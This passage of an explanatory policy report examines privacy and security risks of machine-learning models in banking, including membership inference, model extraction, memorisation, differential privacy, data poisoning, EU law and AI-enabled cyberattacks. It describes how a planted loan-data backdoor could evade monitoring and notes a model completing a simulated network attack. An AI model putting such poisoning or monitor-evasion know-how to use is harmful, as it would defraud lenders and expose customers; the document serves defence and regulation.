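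Jebreel and colleagues consider membership inference a weak threat in practice. If a training file covers a whole population, everyone already knows who is in it. If it covers only a sample, the attacker can't be sure of anyone's confidential details, because the matching record may belong to someone else with the same known features. They also expect a serious attack to be right at least 95 percent of the time, to work on a model good enough to deploy, and to take less computation than training that model. None of the prominent attacks they reviewed met all their conditions.

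Their argument is persuasive for an ordinary mortgage file, where membership reveals little more than that someone has a mortgage. It is weaker for a file of customers in debt restructuring or under investigation for money laundering, because membership is itself sensitive information. Jebreel and colleagues accept this point for addiction treatment records. The 95 percent standard is also strict, since an employer who suspects that a job applicant is deep in debt may act without proof.

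### Re-identification, memory and revealing answers

The 2021 paper warns that people can be re-identified from their behaviour, and the classic financial evidence for this is *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015). The study analysed three months of card transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, only the shop, the day and the price. The team picked random purchases from one person's history and counted how many people in the dataset had made all of them. Four purchases, each known only by shop and day, were enough to single out 90 percent of people. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised the risk of re-identification by 22 percent on average.

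Making the data less precise gave only limited protection. With shops grouped in clusters of 350, dates in 15-day windows and prices in broad bands, four purchases identified fewer than 15 percent of people, but ten identified more than 80 percent. Women and people with high incomes were easier to identify, apparently because of how they divided their time among shops.

An attacker would still need to learn about those purchases, for example from receipts or social media posts, and to know that the person was in the data. The study used a plain search with no machine learning, so it supports the 2021 warning about behavioural data better than it supports the claim that AI creates the danger. Machine learning might still help an attacker when the outside clues are vague or partly wrong.

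Evidence that models memorise training records comes mainly from language models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) estimates how hard it is to extract a given passage from a model, and finds that extraction tends to be easier from larger models. It also finds that some passages are easy to extract even though the model never trained on them. For instance, a model might reproduce a standard loan clause without having seen that particular contract, because the wording is so predictable, whereas nobody could guess an account number from the words around it. A bank that finds a customer's details in a model's output therefore needs to check whether the model could have inferred them or copied them from the prompt before concluding that it memorised them.

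A model's outputs can reveal personal data even if the model hasn't memorized any. Suppose the broker who copied the credit scorer sees that a customer has a 73 percent probability of default, and knows that the customer's debt ratio is 0.6 and account age 0.2. The probability corresponds to a score of 1.0, so the missed-payments figure must be (1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5. The customer may never have been in the training data, and deleting that data would not prevent the disclosure.

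### What staff type into chatbots

Generative AI adds the simpler risk that bank employees will paste confidential material into a public chatbot. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa wrote in 2023 that public systems used people's entries for further training by default. Users could opt out, but Shabsigh and Boukherouaa thought this might make the answers less useful. The providers of several systems also told users that they could not guarantee confidentiality. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Deutsche Bank and others had reportedly barred staff from using ChatGPT.

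An entry can reach a stranger through the model only if the provider trains on it and the model memorises it, but a hacker who breaks into the provider's stored conversations can read it even if neither has happened. Opting out of training therefore addresses only part of the risk, and a bank also has to know how long the provider keeps entries and who can read them. The automatic enrolment that Shabsigh and Boukherouaa described was the practice in August 2023. Providers can change their terms and may offer different ones to businesses and the public, so a bank needs to check the current contract for each product its staff use.

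According to the note, enterprise versions, which providers build for companies, should improve data security. The note still raises the concern that a system gathering material from social media for fraud detection or credit assessment may pick up personal information that people never agreed to share. A private contract with the provider does not protect those people. Enterprise versions might also cost too much for smaller institutions, according to the note, and the staff there would presumably be the most tempted to use free versions.

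### Giving away less in each answer

The easiest defence against extraction is to return less precise answers. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only decisions. If the credit scorer rounded its four probabilities to two decimals, the broker would still recover weights of about 2.01, 3.03 and −0.93 instead of 2, 3 and −1, which is close enough for most purposes.

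Returning only "accept" or "refuse" helps more. Copying models like the scorer then took about 50 times as many queries, around 2,050 on average, because the attacker had to search for the points where the decision flips. Even a perfect search would leave the probabilities uncertain, since doubling all four of the scorer's numbers changes every probability except one half without changing any decision. But honest users also lose useful information. A broker who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the applicant nearly qualified or had no chance, and an investor who buys loans needs the probability to price them.

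Language model providers face a similar choice about how much detail to reveal. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, published on a Chinese financial news site, 许 (2026) reported that models trained on Claude's full written reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a coding test, while models trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Withholding detail made the copies worse, but they were still useful. Anthropic's wider defences also cost it revenue from traffic it turned away and occasionally blocked legitimate requests.

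### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. A randomised training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's record can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely. At ε = 0 the record has no influence, and the model learns nothing. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is about 148. Many practical versions also allow a small probability δ that the limit fails.

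The inequality limits membership inference because it covers every outcome, including the attacker flagging a particular person as a member. The attacker's test can therefore flag members at most e^ε times as often as non-members. The strict test above flags members 50 times as often, which is impossible if ε is below ln 50, or about 3.9. If 1 percent of candidates are members, the chance that a flagged person is a member is at most 2.7 percent at ε = 1 but can reach 60 percent at ε = 5. A supplier's claim that its model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

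A common way to achieve this is to limit how much each record can change the model's weights during training, then add random noise to the combined change. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially when the loan dataset is small. The limit probably also reduces what the model learns from unusual borrowers, whose records would otherwise influence it most. Jebreel and colleagues object that firms may be giving up accuracy to stop attacks that would rarely succeed. Whether this objection holds depends on the data, and a lender could reasonably accept more noise for debt-restructuring records than for car loans.

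Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. This method perfectly protects everyone in the data, yet an attacker can still recover the weights with a few queries. Differential privacy also would not stop the broker from working out a customer's missed payments from the score.

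### Synthetic data

Another option is to train on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Shabsigh and Boukherouaa saw why this appeals to banks, since nobody can attribute the records to a particular person, and they are cheaper for firms that lack their own customer data. But they doubted the quality of the data, because synthetic records may repeat the biases and gaps of the originals, and a generative model may add its own errors. The process is complex enough that a bank might build these flaws into its systems without noticing.

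Synthetic records can still reveal whose data was used to generate them. *MIA-EPT* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the synthetic records, not the model that generated them. It trains simple models on these records to predict each of a person's features from the others, then tests those models on a real person's record. Unusually accurate predictions suggest that the person was in the original data, and the attack identified such people even at low false-alarm rates. A bank can reduce this risk by training the generator with differential privacy, whose guarantee covers every record the generator produces, but the added noise makes those records less representative of real borrowers.

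## Data governance, privacy law and supervision

Even a bank that rounds its models' probabilities and adds noise during training needs data governance, the rules for who may change its data and who checks them. *Powering the Digital Economy* has no section on data governance, but its policy chapter covers most of its elements. On cybersecurity, Boukherouaa and colleagues want regulators to extend existing rules to AI-specific threats. Both suppliers and users of AI would need systems to detect and report attacks, robust protection for training data feeds, and strategies to keep models and data private. On robustness, they call for checks for data poisoning during development, with separation of duties and constant monitoring. The chapter mentions disclosure of data sources only under bias, as part of a plan to prevent discrimination.

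### One loan record, six controls

The paper names these controls but doesn't explain how a bank would run them. The table shows one plausible way to apply each control to a single record, a loan of 1,000 that a customer repaid.

| Where the record is | Control | What the control does | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan application | Disclosed data sources | Notes whether each figure came from the applicant, a payslip or a credit bureau | An accurate record that a fraud ring created on purpose |
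| Loan file | Separation of duties | Stops the employee who records repayments from also choosing the training data | Two employees working together, or an intruder with both passwords |
| Transfer to the training system | Protected data feed | Detects a record that changed on the way | A record that was false before it left |
| Development and testing | Checks for data poisoning | Looks for odd clusters of records and tests the model on trusted loans | A trigger that no trusted loan contains |
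| Model in use | Constant monitoring | Compares predicted with actual defaults and watches for unusual queries | An attack that affects few loans, or a few queries spread over months |
| After an incident | Detection and reporting | Alerts the supervisor, who can warn other banks | An attack that nobody noticed |

Boukherouaa and his co-authors took separation of duties and monitoring from software development, which they consider very similar to building an AI system. The comparison works well for deciding who may release a model, but less well for reviewing data. A programmer can read a colleague's new lines of code and ask what they are for, but someone checking a loan file would struggle to spot a planted loan because it looks like the thousands of other repaid loans.

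Monitoring has a similar weakness. Suppose the beekeeping backdoor gets five bad loans approved in a year. The model gives each a 12 percent chance of default when the true figure is 73 percent, so the lender should expect about three more defaults than the model predicts. If the lender has 10,000 loans and expects 300 defaults, the total will differ from 300 by more than 17 about one year in three through chance alone, so three extra defaults won't stand out. Sorting the results by loan purpose would help, because the lender would then expect 0.6 defaults on the beekeeping loans and see three or four. But a lender that sorts its loans in dozens of ways will also find some groups with unusually many defaults by chance.

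A bank that buys its model usually can't apply the earlier controls itself because the supplier holds the training records, so it can only require them in the contract. The 2021 proposal would bind suppliers too, but it leaves open who is accountable to the supervisor when a purchased model turns out to be poisoned.

The record also falls under data, AI and cybersecurity policy. Li (2021) described strong links between these areas in *Opening Remarks by Deputy Managing Director Bo Li*, which presented findings from three IMF workstreams in November 2021, a few weeks after the paper came out. He called for adapted policies and more cooperation across borders, and acknowledged that it is hard to balance individual privacy with protection from cyber attacks. A lender faces this difficulty when it logs queries to catch someone copying its model, because the logs are a new store of personal data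 that it must protect.

### Whether privacy law covers a trained model

If the customer later asks the bank to delete the loan record, the bank can remove it from the file, but the model's weights will still reflect it. One of the paper's bolder claims concerns whether the law covers those weights. Boukherouaa and colleagues wrote that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "are not designed to deal with the methods of model inversion attacks". They didn't specify which provision falls short.

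The GDPR applies to information about a person if someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. If a trained model contains such information, the bank needs a legal basis for holding the model and must protect it, as it must protect the loan file. If the model is anonymous, the bank can store or share it without following the GDPR. National privacy regulators still had no common position on this in 2024, when Ireland's regulator referred the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which keeps their decisions consistent.

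The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if its developers never meant it to reveal anything about the people in the data. It counts as anonymous only if, for every one of those people, there is an insignificant risk that someone will extract their data from the model itself or obtain it from the model's answers, deliberately or by accident. The model's owner has to supply the evidence, which can include tests against model inversion and membership inference. The Board warned that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested.

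The 2021 claim is therefore partly right. The GDPR has no rule about inversion as a method, but its definition of personal data is broad enough to cover what an inversion attack recovers about an identifiable person. Veale, Binns and Edwards had already addressed the legal question in a 2018 paper on model inversion and data protection law, which the Board's opinion cites.

The test is hard to apply because the EDPB put no number on "insignificant". The credit scorer would probably pass, but a large neural network is harder to judge. The EDPB standard is much stricter than that of Jebreel and colleagues, who count an attack as serious only if it is nearly always right. Under the EDPB standard, if an attacker could pick out one unusual borrower, that would count against the whole model, even if the attack failed on everyone else. The EDPB does let regulators consider who can access a model,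 so a bank may need to do less testing on a model that only its employees use than on a model open to the public.

The opinion gives banks reasons to adopt some of the 2021 controls. If a regulator can't confirm that a supposedly anonymous model is anonymous, it may find that the bank has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has attacked the model. Before deploying a supplier's model that contains personal data, a bank should also check whether the supplier built it lawfully, including where the data came from. Disclosure of data sources, which the IMF paper proposed as a remedy for bias, would make this check easier.

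The anonymity test concerns people whose records trained the model, so it misses some attacks on a credit model. It doesn't cover the broker who worked out a customer's missed payments from a score if that customer wasn't in the training data, although the GDPR would still apply to what the broker learned. The test also doesn't stop anyone from copying a model that holds no personal data. Other laws and contracts have to protect against copying.

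In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, as Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains. Whether information counted as personal would have depended more on who held it. A supplier that held a bank's model but had no means of identifying the bank's customers might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. Member states' governments resisted. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May 2026 deleted the new test, and in June the reform was still before the Council, where those governments negotiate.

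A separate change did become law in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the circumstances in which firms may use especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. Firms may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The change shows how the 2021 proposals for bias checks and stronger privacy can conflict. A lender often can't tell whether its model treats an ethnic group unfairly without knowing who belongs to that group, but holding that information gives an intruder more to steal.

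### What the law now requires of AI systems

On cybersecurity, the EU's AI Act adopts much of what Boukherouaa and his co-authors proposed. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Developers must guard against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality, a list that closely matches the one in the IMF paper. Article 15 also covers poisoned pre-trained components, which matters to a bank that builds on another company's language model.

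The duty requires these measures only "where appropriate". Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't require them to state how accurate it remains under attack. A lender could therefore buy a credit scorer with an accuracy figure for honest applications but none for altered ones.

Article 15 also requires resilience to errors and faults that involve no attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes hostile disturbances from natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of data a model receives, and identifies legal challenges in the provisions on both. If a lender's defaults rise unexpectedly, it may not know whether someone poisoned its model or the economy got worse, and the two problems need different remedies.

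Article 15 does not yet bind credit scorers. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as National Law Review notes. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed it because technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not in place on time.

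Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a developer has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The regulation's explanation of this grace period doesn't mention retraining. If retraining on new loans doesn't count as a design change, a credit-scoring system sold in 2027 could be retrained for years on new records, including poisoned ones, without having to comply with Article 15.

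Banks in the EU already have duties under another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), describes DORA as one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind. DORA governs a financial firm's technology in general, including incident reporting and reliance on outside suppliers, so it applies to the systems behind a credit scorer regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Article 15 of the AI Act covers how developers build the model. Together the two laws cover most of the 2021 proposals, although a bank can report a backdoor only after finding it.

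Other countries have relied more on the rules they already had. In 2021, Boukherouaa and colleagues contrasted authorities in Singapore and the Netherlands, which had taken a broad approach to AI, with others that considered existing regulation sufficient. According to Adrian and colleagues, the United States still relies mostly on existing banking regulation and sector guidance. This avoids duplicate rules, but examiners must work out for themselves that a general duty to protect data also covers the records used to train a model.

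Firms and regulators take the risk seriously. Adrian and colleagues cite a March 2025 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which surveyed financial institutions and its own member regulators. Market participants rated cybersecurity the highest of all AI-related risks. However, the IMF note's summary of this result doesn't distinguish between the fear that someone will poison a firm's model and the fear that someone will use AI to break into its network.

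### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

In their 2023 note, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa discussed both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI models under cybersecurity. They warned that criminals could use generative AI to write more sophisticated phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, and to make deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images of real people. They also listed attacks on the models themselves, including "jailbreaking" prompts that get around a model's rules. The two kinds of attack call for different controls, such as teaching staff to recognise a fake phone call from the finance director and protecting a model's training feed from corrupted loan data.

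By June 2026, IMF staff were putting much more weight on attacks that use AI. Rangachary Ravikumar, who had worked on the 2021 paper, wrote a new note with Adrian and three others. They argue that the main danger to financial stability comes more from the speed, frequency and breadth of familiar attacks than from new types. Banks share cloud services, operating systems and open-source software, so if AI finds a flaw in one of these, attackers may be able to exploit it at many banks before the banks can repair it.

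Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that activity by attackers using AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025. On average, intruders took 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network. Adrian and colleagues also describe Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. In internal tests, it found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network without human help.

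Adrian and colleagues only briefly mention weaknesses in AI systems themselves. They observe that these weaknesses can give attackers more to target, and that badly governed AI can threaten stability even when nobody means harm. They don't discuss data poisoning, input attacks or model inversion. Their main recommendations are to limit how far an intruder can spread, recover quickly, use automated defences that work as fast as the attacks, and cooperate with private companies.

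The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, took a similar view that August. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. In the press release on his letter, FSB (2026) said the most immediate concern raised by the most advanced AI models was their effect on cyber risk. Bailey urged governments to support the safe release and deployment of such models, and urged financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could withstand and recover from attacks. Seers reported for Reuters that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models.

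A supervisor worried about the whole financial system has good reasons to focus first on attacks that use AI. Attackers are already using AI, whereas the known poisonings of credit and fraud models are laboratory experiments. A flaw in shared software can also affect many banks at once more easily than a corrupted credit model usually can.

Attacks on AI may still be worth worrying about because good recovery plans may not help against them. A bank hit by ransomware, which locks up its files, can restore them from the previous day's backup. But if someone poisoned a lending model's training data with false loan records two years ago, the recent backups contain those records too. The bank would have to find out when the poisoning began, remove the false records and retrain the model, while still making loan decisions. Poisoning also does its damage slowly, so a supervisor who looks mainly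 for sudden disruption may overlook it.

Attacks on AI models and attacks that use AI can make each other worse. The 2021 paper described the need for privileged access as a barrier to data poisoning, but an intruder who uses AI to find a flaw in the bank's software may get that access much more easily. Automated defences that rely on machine learning also give attackers another model to poison or deceive. If a bank's intrusion detector learns from network traffic, an attacker might send slightly suspicious traffic for months until the detector classifies it as normal.

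They do compete for money, staff and time. Adrian and colleagues point out that emerging and developing economies often have fewer supervisors and less access to advanced defensive tools. An authority with only a few technology specialists would have good reason to examine shared suppliers and recovery plans before individual credit models.

Speed can also conflict with careful review. Separation of duties deliberately slows changes down, and Shabsigh and Boukherouaa called for close human supervision of generative AI in proportion to the risk. But an intruder who can spread through a network in 29 minutes leaves little time for a second person's approval. Adrian and colleagues want automated defences to work alongside human oversight, but they don't explain how to divide the tasks. One workable division would let software block an account or disconnect a computer immediately, since staff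 can reverse those steps the same day. Two people would have to approve any change to the training data or the release of a new model.
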